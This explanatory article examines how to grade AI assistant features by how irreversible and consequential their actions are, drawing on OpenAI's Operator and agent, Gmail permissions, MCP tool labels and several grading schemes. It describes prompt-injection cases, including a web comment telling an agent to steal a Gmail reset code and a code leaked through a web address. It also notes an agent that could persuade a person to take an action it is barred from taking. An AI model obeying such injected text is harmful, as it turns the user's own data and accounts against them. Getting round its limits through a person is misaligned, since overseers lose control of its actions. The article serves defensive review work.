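# Irreversible and consequential actions as a test of how risky an AI assistant feature is

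## From assistants that answer to assistants that act

An AI assistant is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes requests in ordinary language. Early assistants mostly answered these requests by explaining, summarising, translating and looking things up. Newer ones also act on websites and in connected accounts for their users, so they can send messages, spend money, delete files and change settings. One way to judge how risky such a product is, therefore, is to ask whether anything it can do outside the conversation would be irreversible or consequential.

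Suppose a user wants the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. One assistant compares prices at four shops and replies with a shop and a price. Another makes the same comparison, then orders the eggs and pays with the card on file. If both misread the same page and mistake a box of six for a dozen, the user of the first assistant will probably notice the error on the shop's page before paying. The second assistant will already have charged the card for half the eggs and a delivery fee, and the user will learn of the purchase from the receipt. An early user of OpenAI's Operator learned of an egg purchase this way in 2025.

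An assistant that places orders can misread a request in the same way as one that only answers, but its mistakes take effect without a person checking them first, unless its designers add that step. When an assistant only answers, a person sees the total, the quantity and the address and agrees to them before ordering. An assistant that orders also gives outsiders a reason to interfere, since anyone who can steer it can control what is charged to the card.

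An assistant that only searches can still do harm. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine can injure someone who trusts it, but only if someone takes the medicine. Comparing this assistant with one that acts isolates the harm that acting adds.

### What a feature can reach

An *assistant feature* is something an AI assistant product can do for its user, such as finding a free table at a restaurant. Features are part of the product, not the model. If a developer connects an existing model to a booking service, the product gains a feature even though the model hasn't changed.

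Features work through *tools*, which are functions that the model can call to read from another system or act on it. A calendar tool, for instance, might take a date and return that day's appointments. If the other system holds a user's account, the company that runs the account limits what a connected application may do there by granting it a *permission scope*, a named set of rights. A mail provider may offer one scope for reading mail and another for reading and sending it, and the consent screen shows the user which one the application is requesting.

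*Read access* is the ability to retrieve information, such as a bank balance, when the retrieval isn't meant to change anything. *Write access* is the ability to create, change, send, buy or delete something outside the conversation, for example by moving a dentist's appointment. A product can have read access to an account through one route and write access through another. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, its second browser-using assistant, the agent could reach a mailbox or calendar through "connectors", which are links to outside accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explained that the agent could use connectors to summarise the day's inbox or find free time slots, but would still prompt the user to log in through its browser to take action on those sites.

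### Irreversible and consequential

An *irreversible action*, such as posting a letter, is one that cannot be undone, or that would take effort or money out of proportion to the task to undo. A *consequential action* is one that could materially harm the user or other people if it were wrong, whether or not it can be undone. Changing the account that receives an employee's salary is consequential, even though the employee can change it back before payday.

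An irreversible action is not always a consequential one, although the worst cases are both. A large sum sent to the wrong party, for example, may never come back. Buying a box of six eggs is also final for practical purposes, since the shop may not take groceries back and returning them would be more trouble than they are worth, but a mistaken purchase does little harm. Now suppose an assistant, asked to share one document with a colleague, opens a whole folder of medical letters to anyone who has the link. The owner can restore the old setting in a few seconds, but that does nothing about any copies a stranger made in the meantime.

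Whether the folder case is irreversible depends on what counts as the effect. The user can change the sharing setting back but can't undo a disclosure that results from it, and nobody knows when the assistant acts whether one will happen. A reviewer who asked only "can the user undo this?" would see that the setting can be changed back and pass the feature. A reviewer who also asked about the stakes would catch the problem without having to decide whether the action is reversible.

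According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI based its policy for Operator on the potential of tasks and actions to harm the user or others and on how easy it would be to reverse a bad outcome. Its example is buying shoes, which involves searching, going to the checkout and completing the purchase. Buying the wrong pair would inconvenience and frustrate the user, so the policy called for safeguards on that last step.

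When OpenAI tested the model without safeguards, it grouped several mistakes together as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, which shows how easily irreversibility and severity can be confused. One mistake was a wrong item in a food delivery order, and another was a medication reminder set for the wrong date. The food order is similar to the eggs example. The reminder is quick to correct if someone notices the error before a dose is missed.

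### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent with its own browser. The model looks at screenshots of a web page and then types, clicks and scrolls as a person would, so it needs no special connection to the site. It could fill in forms, order groceries or book a campsite, and OpenAI trained it to hand control back to the user for logins and payment details. On 23 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing Operator's original GPT-4o-based model with one based on its reasoning model o3. In July it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, and the Operator website has since closed.

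OpenAI released ChatGPT agent for the Pro, Plus and Team plans on 17 July 2025, and its release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), record the extension to Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August. The product combined Operator's browser with deep research, an existing feature that gathers sources over many steps and writes a report. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists two more components, a terminal for running code with limited network access and the connectors. One sample request at the launch was to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, a task similar to the egg errand but with more items to buy. OpenAI acknowledged that the expanded tools and broader user base raised the product's overall risk, even though it had strengthened Operator's controls and added others.

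OpenAI has also withdrawn ChatGPT agent. The product's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, still offered agent mode in June 2026. By September, OpenAI had added a notice at the top of the page saying that the agent "is no longer available", without giving a date for the withdrawal. Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent in 2026* (2026) was still quoting the notice in November.

The notice directs readers to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across a user's apps and files, which OpenAI introduced on 9 July 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026) listed Operator and ChatGPT agent among its predecessors, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork among its competitors. Since 25 August, ChatGPT Work has been able to do tasks on some websites that require the user to sign in. OpenAI promises in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the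 agent will always ask for confirmation before consequential actions, such as completing a reservation or a payment. On 29 September, OpenAI added "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. The user sets limits on what dots may do on their own.

So the published tests of Operator and ChatGPT agent cover products that nobody can use now. They remain useful because the product on sale today uses the same method, in which the assistant acts but stops to ask at certain points, though the test results may not apply to it.

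### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorted the new risks of Operator by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned", in the company's word. A misaligned user asks for something harmful, a misaligned model makes a harmful mistake, and a misaligned website is controlled by someone trying to make the assistant act against its user. The ability to act makes each risk more serious, though in different ways.

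An assistant that can act can carry out tasks for a user with a harmful aim. OpenAI gives the example of a request to order a regulated chemical for delivery to a home address, which Operator refuses. An assistant that only answers could at worst have told this user where to buy the chemical, but one with write access could have placed the order. The harm may fall on third parties, who have no chance to undo the action. Asking the user for approval does not protect them, since this user would give it.

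A mistaken model pursues the user's goal but makes an error. OpenAI's examples range from a typo in a sent email to a large transfer to the wrong party. The egg example describes this case, and the two scales are most useful here because the same error, such as misreading a line on a screen, can be trivial or ruinous depending on which button the assistant presses next.

The hostile website works through *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in content the assistant reads to make it act against the user's wishes. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent gives an example. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. On a web page, the agent reads a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another site. The theft requires the agent to be able to both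 read the mailbox and send the code out. If the agent could only report back to its user, the comment might still spoil the restaurant recommendation, but the attacker would have a much harder time getting the code. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said that a successful attack can do more damage because the agent can take direct actions.

The strongest sign that acting matters in its own right comes from May 2025, when OpenAI moved Operator to a version of o3, a model already in use. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that Operator "takes actions in the real world, introducing novel risks compared to o3". The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained this version further to use a computer. But the company attributed the new risks to the actions and did not claim that the model had become more intelligent.

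What a feature can do therefore limits how much harm it can cause, whether the user, the model or a web page is at fault. How often harm occurs depends instead on the safeguards, how many users intend harm, how often the model makes mistakes and how many pages are set up to trick it.

### Asking first, and telling the public

The most important safeguard here is the *confirmation gate*, where the assistant must stop and get the user's approval before it acts. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator drafts an email requesting a password reset and then asks whether to send it. OpenAI describes the actions that require confirmation as "critical" or "risky" in Operator's system card, "significant" in the launch post, and "high-impact" on the later help page. None of these adjectives makes clear whether an action qualifies because it can't be undone or because its consequences are serious.

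*Confirmation recall* is the share of cases needing confirmation in which the assistant asks for it. If an assistant makes ten purchases in a month that all need approval, and asks before nine of them, its recall is 90%. Recall doesn't account for unnecessary requests, so an assistant that asked before every click would score 100% even though the constant questions would frustrate its user.

*Watch mode* is OpenAI's setting that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops watching. For example, if a user has Operator sorting a Gmail inbox and switches to another page, Operator stops. Watch mode requires the user to be present throughout, whereas a confirmation gate is triggered only by particular actions.

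Developers describe such safeguards in a *system card*, a public report on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or product. Operator's card, for example, lists the kinds of mistake that OpenAI found. OpenAI issued an *addendum*, an update to an earlier card, when Operator moved to o3. A *documentation trigger* is a rule stating which product changes require the developer to publish a new or updated card. One such rule would be to publish a system card with every new model. That rule would not apply if an assistant that could only read a user's calendar gained the ability to cancel meetings while still running on the same model.

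That gap raises two questions. The first is how a reviewer should grade what a feature can do, given that how much is at stake in an action and whether it can be undone do not always match. The second is whether gaining write access should by itself require a developer to publish new safety documentation, even if the model has not changed. The second question depends on the first, because write access covers both labeling an email and emptying a bank account, and a rule based on write access alone would require a report for both.

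## Deciding whether a feature only reads or can also write

A feature's name and marketing rarely show whether it has write access. "Help with your inbox" could describe a search box or an assistant that answers the user's mail. To find out, a reviewer can list every tool the model can call while the feature is on, including general ones such as a browser, and find the permission scopes under which those tools run. The reviewer can then write down what each tool could change with those permissions if the model called it at the wrong moment or with the wrong inputs.

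Developers who follow OpenAI's *Define tools*, a guide to connecting outside services to ChatGPT, record which account or role each tool needs and what data or outside state it can change before they build anything. The guide's example is a project-management service with five tools. `list_projects` and `get_project` only retrieve information, `create_project` and `update_project` change it, and `archive_project` makes what OpenAI calls a consequential change. OpenAI also advises developers to put operations that need different permissions or carry different risks in separate tools. Separate tools are easier to review, because a single `manage_project` tool would have to count as a write tool even if the model mostly used it to look things up.

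The reviewer needs both the tools and the scopes because either can cover actions that the other does not. A tool for sending mail fails if the user has granted only permission to read. A scope can also allow sending before the product has a tool for it, and the developer could then add one without showing the user another consent screen.

### Gmail in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's connection to Gmail has broader permissions than its description suggests. The Gmail entry in OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* reads "Find emails, pull out useful details, and draft replies", which suggests that the user does the sending. But OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, the Traditional Chinese edition of a help page on connected Google accounts, lists a single Gmail scope, `gmail.modify`. Google's developer documentation defines this scope as permission to read, compose and send email from the account. It excludes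 only immediate, permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Notebookcheck reported the same scope and definition.

ChatGPT can send email. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the writer checked a message that ChatGPT proposed to send and clicked Allow. It reached the writer's work inbox seconds later, but without the attachment. Users can also send email from the blocks where ChatGPT drafts text on the web, according to Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web*. The inventory therefore has at least three entries under one scope: searching mail, which reads, and drafting and sending it, which both write.

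OpenAI could not have requested permission to draft emails without permission to send them, because every scope on Google's list that lets an application manage drafts also lets it send them. But it could have requested only `gmail.readonly` for people who just want to search. Instead, someone who connects Gmail so that ChatGPT can find old receipts also gives it permission to send mail in their name.

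OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting that lets users have ChatGPT read without asking but ask before making changes. The setting controls when ChatGPT asks, but changing it does not revoke any Google permissions the user has granted. A reviewer should therefore record write access whatever the default setting is, and treat the setting as a safeguard.

A ChatGPT administrator can also disable an action, and a Google administrator can refuse to approve a scope. Google Drive has separate scopes for reading files and for creating, sharing or deleting them. OpenAI notes that someone without the wider approval may be able to view a file but get an error when trying to update it. Gmail's single scope covers both reading and sending, so an organisation that wants ChatGPT to read mail but never send it has to disable the sending action in ChatGPT.

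### Where reading shades into writing

Saving a draft is a write because it changes the mailbox, but nobody else receives the draft and the user can delete it. The main danger is that a hurried user may send it with one click. The sensible entry is "writes, little at stake", with a separate check for a tool that sends email.

Marking mail as read is an even smaller change, and an assistant can do it by accident. Opening a message in Gmail's ordinary web page marks it as read, so a user who relies on bold type to find unanswered mail may miss a letter from the hospital. This is still read access because the retrieval wasn't meant to change anything, but the side effect belongs in the inventory.

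A web request is harder to classify, because fetching a page can also send data out. A browser opens a page by sending the site a GET request, the standard way to retrieve something, and the address in that request can contain data. Suppose a hidden instruction gets an assistant to open an address ending in `?code=481516`, where the number is a password reset code from the user's mail. Whoever runs the site can then read the code in the server's log. This can happen without any change to the site, and the developer may have built the tool only to fetch pages. The user can cancel a reset code, but could not take back a diagnosis sent the same way.

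At launch, OpenAI let ChatGPT agent's terminal make only GET requests, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones, and associated information. Allowing only GET requests would not have stopped a leak by itself, for the reason just given. Restricting what the terminal could download probably helped more, since an attacker would need some way to see the requests that were still allowed. These limits applied only to the terminal, and the agent could also type into forms in its visual browser.

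Browsers and terminals are hard to inventory because they can do almost anything. A browser has no list of permissions to check, and once the user has logged in to a shop, an assistant using the browser can press any button there that the user could. A terminal with full access can delete files or run a program that the model has just written. The reviewer therefore has to record both as "can write", and then learns more by asking which accounts the user has logged in to and which sites or files the tool can reach.

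The more a feature can read, the more private data an attacker could take. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent, working in its visual browser, would resist attempts at *data exfiltration*, in which an attacker tries to get private data out. The model resisted in 78% of cases when the data was already in the conversation, and in 67% when it would have had to fetch the data first. The lower rate is surprising because the second kind of attack requires the model to do more, but the two sets of cases may not have been equally hard. The o3 version of Operator resisted more often on both tests (80% and 75%), and the GPT-4o version less often (75% and 58%).

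OpenAI chose deliberately difficult cases and tested the model without the monitors, confirmation requests and other protections around it, so a 33% failure rate doesn't mean that a third of real attacks would succeed. But in each failure, the action that sent data out could be as small as loading a web address or filling in a text box, and the harm would depend mostly on what the assistant had been able to read. Data can also get out without an attacker, and OpenAI considered the risk that the agent would type personal information into an online form when the user hadn't expected to share it.

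Google's classes of scope don't separate reading from writing. The right to view all of a user's mail is in the "restricted" class, which has the most demanding checks, along with `gmail.modify`. The right to send mail without reading it is one class lower, and the right to edit labels is in the lowest. A reviewer who used these classes to tell reading from writing would classify viewing mail as writing, and sending mail or editing labels as reading.

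### What a tool's label is worth

Many assistants connect to outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program called a *server* offers tools, and the *client*, the software running the assistant, calls them. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four labels to each tool. A post on the standard's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains what the labels mean and what a client should assume when one is missing.

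| Label | Claim when true | Assumption when missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify it |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | They may |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | Repeating it may not be safe |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open world of outside entities | It does |

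The defaults are cautious, but many servers have no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. People also disagree about what the labels mean. Under the definition in the table, a developer could mark a tool that sends email as non-destructive, because sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing. OpenAI tells developers to set `destructiveHint` to true when a tool can cause irreversible or hard-to-reverse outcomes, which would include a sent email. But OpenAI also refers developers to the MCP specification for the canonical definitions, so a careful developer could defend either label.

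Even a clear label can be wrong. A server's author can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files, and the protocol can't prevent this. When contributors were designing the labels, the MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers altogether. Model Context Protocol recounts that the contributors compromised by calling every label a hint, requiring clients to distrust it unless they trust the server, and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

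According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, this setting for people who connect their own servers treats any tool without the `readOnlyHint` label as a write tool, and write tools need the user's confirmation by default. In *My MCP Tools Were Showing as Write Tools in ChatGPT Dev Mode*, Taylor describes having this problem with tools that only fetched articles and fixing it by adding labels. A false label is worse than a missing one, which only adds some extra clicks, because a tool that writes could then run without confirmation.

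OpenAI checks the servers that developers submit to it. A developer's forum post, *MCP submission blocked*, quotes the form as requiring a true or false value for three of the labels on every tool, and mentions a written justification for each. OpenAI's staff can compare the justification with the tool's behaviour, but it still comes from the developer. The scope gives a reviewer better evidence. If the tool can access an account only through a read-only scope, the account provider will refuse any attempt to write there, regardless of the label. Model Context Protocol similarly advises developers who need a guarantee against data leaks to use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

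A label on a single tool can't describe what happens when the model uses several tools together. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a server for reading the calendar and a tool for running code. The calendar server didn't need to be able to send anything, because the code tool could.

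The inventory has to include every tool available in the same session, even tools that belong to other features. It should also record how text from outsiders enters the session. In ChatGPT Work, for example, eligible users can set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can start one by sending an email that meets the user's conditions. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels. It is one of several proposals under discussion that could help a client detect when all three parts of the trifecta are present.

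### How common action tools have become

Tools that take actions now account for most use in the largest public sample of AI agent tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found the servers on GitHub and the Smithery registry, then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code.

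The same model sorted the tools into three groups, following a scheme from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Perception* tools access and read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools directly change something external. The model classified each tool using its name, description and inputs. The model's instructions gave fetching database records as an example of perception, calculating statistics as reasoning, and executing a trade or running Python code as action. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

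Action tools include some that may not have write access, such as tools for logging in or for running code in a sandbox, where the program may change nothing outside. Stein also took the tool descriptions from the servers' own documentation, so a tool that its developer described wrongly could have ended up in the wrong group.

Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. If every published tool counts once, Stein's figures are 36% for action and 51% for perception, so the 65% depends heavily on which servers people chose to install.

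General-purpose tools work in an open environment such as the web or a whole computer. Stein attributes the rise in action tools largely to them, and gives Playwright, which automates a browser, as an example. They grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could act. By contrast, 95% of perception tool downloads were of tools confined to a narrow setting, such as one service's data. The human labellers agreed with the model less often about whether a tool was general-purpose or narrow, 72% of the time. Still, if the figures are roughly right, about half of downloads are of tools for which an inventory can record little more than "can write".

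Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records from two sites where programmers get software packages. The records count installations, not how often a model called a tool, and they can count the same developer again for each new virtual machine. They leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in consumer chatbots, such as ChatGPT's Gmail connection. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

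Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server offers fifteen tools for clicking and typing and five for reading the page. One installation adds fifteen uses to the action total and five to the perception total, even if the assistant only ever reads. The change is so large that the trend towards servers that can act is probably real, but the 65% doesn't measure what share of agents' steps are writes.

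To estimate how much was at stake, Stein matched each tool to a work task and then to an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O\*NET surveys workers about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or money. The survey rates these effects from 0 to 100, and Stein called anything above 75 high-stakes and 50 to 75 medium. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance had more action tools in its high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicted. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

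This method scores the job rather than the action, so a tool that restarts a computer and one that erases its database could both get the systems administrator's score. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handled the lower-stakes parts of the work, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. Stein suggests that as action tools become the majority, future studies might sort them more finely, by how reversible and consequential their actions are.

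## Grading an action by its stakes and by how easily it can be undone

An inventory of write tools lists saving a draft alongside paying an invoice, so a reviewer still has to decide which entries matter. AI developers, academics and a Singaporean regulator have proposed ways to grade what an assistant can do. Most of these methods are based on how much harm a mistake would cause and how hard it would be to undo, but some grade a single action, some a tool and some a whole agent. The grades have different uses, from deciding when the assistant should ask before acting to deciding whether a company should deploy it.

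### Grades that decide when a person steps in

In its policy for Operator, OpenAI considered the possible harm and ease of reversal of both tasks (the user's goals) and actions (the steps towards them). It required safeguards, such as confirmation, for purchases and other financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. It barred the agent from some tasks entirely, including buying and selling stocks. A user who buys shares by mistake can sell them a minute later, so the ban probably had more to do with the possible loss than with reversibility.

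OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, and found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. It counted eight of them as easily reversed, meaning within a few minutes. The other five included two cases in which the model wrongly removed labels from many emails at once. Putting one label back takes seconds, but after a bulk removal the user may have to work out which emails had it.

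OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a scheme in which developers rate each of their agent's tools as low, medium or high risk. The factors include whether the tool can write data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The rating can automatically trigger a safeguard, such as pausing for further checks before the agent runs a high-risk tool, or handing over to a person. OpenAI doesn't give weights for the factors, so two careful developers could rate the same tool differently.

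One rating per tool can also be too coarse. OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds, but an agent would probably use the same tool to refund £5 and £5,000. The developer could rate the tool high-risk and have someone approve the small refunds too, or add a separate check on the amount.

The guide recommends this oversight until developers have more confidence in the agent's reliability. Shavit and colleagues are more cautious in OpenAI's 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They argue that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. They leave open whether some actions, such as forming a legal contract, should always need approval, however reliable the agent is.

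Reliability alone may not show how risky an action is, so it makes sense to grade the stakes separately from the chance of a mistake. Suppose an agent sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, and the money is never recovered. If every payment is £20, the average loss is 2p per payment. If every payment is £50,000, the average loss is £50, but one user loses the full £50,000 and the others lose nothing. A more reliable agent would lower the average without making that one loss any smaller.

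In the white paper, OpenAI also proposes giving users a log of what the agent has done, which slows the agent down less than asking for approval. Actions that a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval, so reversibility can help a developer decide which kind of check an action needs.

### What it takes to undo something

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, studied what can happen when an agent operates a phone app for its user. All but one of the team worked at Apple, and Zhang was an intern there. They began with three degrees of reversibility, but 12 experts who discussed the draft in workshops thought the matter was more complicated. The final version has five:

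- The user can undo the action in one step, such as switching off dark mode.
- Undoing it takes several steps, such as proving ownership to restore a deleted account.
- The user has to undo it before a deadline. Some messaging apps, for example, let people retract a message for only two minutes.
- The difficulty depends on the stage. A customer can simply cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards.
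- The user needs outside help, for example from customer service.

A separate category covers what remains after the user undoes the action. For example, when someone reverts an edit to a shared document, the reverted text may remain in the document's history. The taxonomy has ten general categories and 35 specific ones, including effects on other people, delayed effects and whether the user can easily check that the action worked.

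To test whether language models could apply these categories, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to record actions in common apps that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Trained annotators graded the 209 usable recordings by how much control they would want. *Minimum* impact meant an agent could go ahead without asking, *moderate* meant the annotators would want to confirm the action or see a summary first, and *significant* meant they would want to step in themselves. About half the recordings (49.3%) were moderate, and the rest were split almost evenly between the other two levels.

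The best model, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screenshots, chose the same impact level as the annotators 58.37% of the time. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. GPT-4 scored this high only with the taxonomy, annotated examples and instructions to reason step by step, and scored 25.84% without them. But Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 55.98% without the taxonomy and slightly lower with it. The models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant.

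The models that gave usable answers scored between 46.56% and 67.13% on reversibility. These scores are hard to interpret because the first two annotators chose the same kind of reversibility only 55.5% of the time. When they disagreed, a third annotator decided the answer, so a model could be marked wrong for an answer that one of the trained annotators had chosen.

The models date from 2024, and current ones might do much better. Human disagreement about reversibility is more likely to persist. The first two annotators still agreed on the overall impact level 95.0% of the time, which suggests people can agree on whether an assistant should ask without agreeing on how reversible an action is. A reviewer could therefore use a rough scale for reversibility and use the time saved to assess the stakes.

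### Grading a whole agent or a whole job

A single grade for a whole agent lets a reviewer compare products. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades an agent's *efficacy*, its ability to perceive and affect its environment, from E.0 to E.5. The other three dimensions in the paper's profile of an agent are autonomy, goal complexity and generality.

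An agent's efficacy grade depends on how much it can change and where it acts. Its impact is constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and its environment is simulated, mediated (the agent affects the outside world only through people) or physical. With each list numbered from 1 to 3 in that order, the grade is the sum of the two numbers minus 1. An agent with intermediate impact (2) in a mediated environment (2) gets E.3. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment.

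An assistant that sends mail and buys groceries doesn't fit neatly into these environments. It acts in real accounts, so the environment isn't simulated, but it can pay without a person's help and without handling a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grading scale a heuristic and suggest that other versions could include speed, scale and reversibility. They also point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and environment. The grade could therefore rise when a developer adds a tool.

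One proposed measure of impact is *empowerment*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. An agent scoring above 0 but below 0.33 would have constrained impact, and one scoring 0.67 or more would have comprehensive impact. But having many options is different from being able to do much harm. An agent that could rearrange a music library in thousands of ways might score higher than one whose only choice was whether to delete a hospital's records.

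Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published voluntary guidance for organisations that want to deploy agents. The first version came out on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates the severity of a failure from its probability. Severity depends on factors such as the type of work, access to sensitive data, read or write access and reversibility. Probability depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. IMDA treats a meeting as easy to reschedule and an email sent outside the organisation as harder to reverse.

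IMDA doesn't combine its factors into a score, but one of its case studies shows how a company turned similar factors into rules. Dayos, which sells automation software, uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, went into a low-severity, fully reversible tier. The agent handles these with the user's confirmation and without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For the next 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent takes no part in the last 10%, which includes security changes and new software for live systems.

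Dayos argues that mistakes in the lowest tier do no lasting damage because every action there is reversible. That may not be true of every access request, since someone who loses access to the payroll files may still remember what they read.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has the narrower purpose of limiting the worst effects of prompt injection. The rule allows an agent any two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but also covers an attacker who wants to delete a user's files without stealing them.

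Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, has access to old messages and can reply, so it has all three properties. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

The rule doesn't depend on how much damage an action could do. In another of Meta's examples, developers want a coding agent to change a company's live systems with as little human involvement as possible. The agent satisfies the rule if the developers filter out untrusted data, even though it could still delete a customer database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

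### What the grades can miss

An action is often easier to undo for the user than for the other people it affects. If an assistant sends a colleague's medical news to the whole office, the user can apologise, but the colleague can't make anyone forget it. Operator's policy covered harm to "the user or others". The four factors in OpenAI's guide for developers don't mention other people, though a developer could add effects on them as a factor. Zhang and colleagues' first draft also had no category for effects on other users, but they added one after the workshops.

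The number of records affected gets less attention, although it can change both the stakes and the reversibility. A wrong label on one email is a nuisance that takes seconds to fix, but fixing 5,000 one by one could take hours. OpenAI's list of Operator's mistakes includes bulk removals of labels among the serious ones. But neither OpenAI's guide for developers nor Meta's rule includes the number of records affected, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention scale only as a possible addition.

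Reversibility also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. If a user has two minutes to retract a message, the option doesn't help when a confused reply ten minutes later is the first sign of a mistake. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who uses an app to turn off their garden watering and learns from the water bill that it never stopped. They included delay and ease of checking in the taxonomy, but couldn't test models on them because almost all their recordings showed immediate effects that were easy to verify. A reviewer could compare the time limit for undoing an action with the time a user would probably take to notice a mistake. At Dayos, an audit helps only if the engineers can still reverse the mistake when the reviewer finds it.

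Steps that seem harmless one at a time can also do harm together. Suppose an assistant tidies a user's files by moving some medical letters into a folder called "Family", and the user later asks it to share that folder with their cousins. A reviewer might give a low grade to moving a file within the same account and a moderate one to sharing a folder with named relatives, but neither grade would show that the cousins could now read the letters.

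Mistakes are more likely to happen and spread in long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a task with 100 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one mistake. IMDA describes how an agent that invents an inventory figure could order far too much or too little, even if it places the order correctly. OpenAI's white paper gives the example of an agent that isn't allowed to take some action but can send email, and so persuades a person to take the action for it. A reviewer who graded only the email tool might miss this risk.

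Meta's rule comes closest to grading combinations because it covers everything the agent can do in a session. But it would not catch the mistake with the medical letters, which happened without an outsider tricking the assistant. To find such cases, a reviewer has to grade the tools and also work through a few realistic tasks from beginning to end.

### Six actions under two schemes

The table grades six actions of an imaginary assistant for mail, calendar and shopping. The first grade uses the factors in OpenAI's guide for developers. Because the guide doesn't weight these factors, the table grades reading as low, writing that is easy to undo and costs nothing as medium, and writing that is hard to undo or spends money as high. The second grade uses Zhang and colleagues' three levels and draws on their taxonomy to judge what a cautious user might want. The grades are illustrations, and neither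 source grades this exact list.

| Action | Tool rating | Impact level | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Low | Minimum | It changes nothing |
| Save a draft | Medium | Minimum | It writes, but nobody else sees it |
| Send an email to a stranger | High | Moderate | The user can't make the stranger unread it |
| Bulk-remove labels | Medium | Moderate | Undoing it may take many steps |
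| Share a folder publicly | Medium | Significant | Closing the folder doesn't recover copies |
| Buy groceries | High | Moderate | It spends money, but usually not much |

Some of the differences come from the scales themselves. An action with moderate impact requires a person's approval, and a high-rated tool may require it too, so the two schemes could treat the email and the groceries the same way. The draft gets a medium tool rating because it is a write and, in Gmail, needs a permission that also allows sending. Its impact level is lower because that level describes only what happens when the assistant saves the draft.

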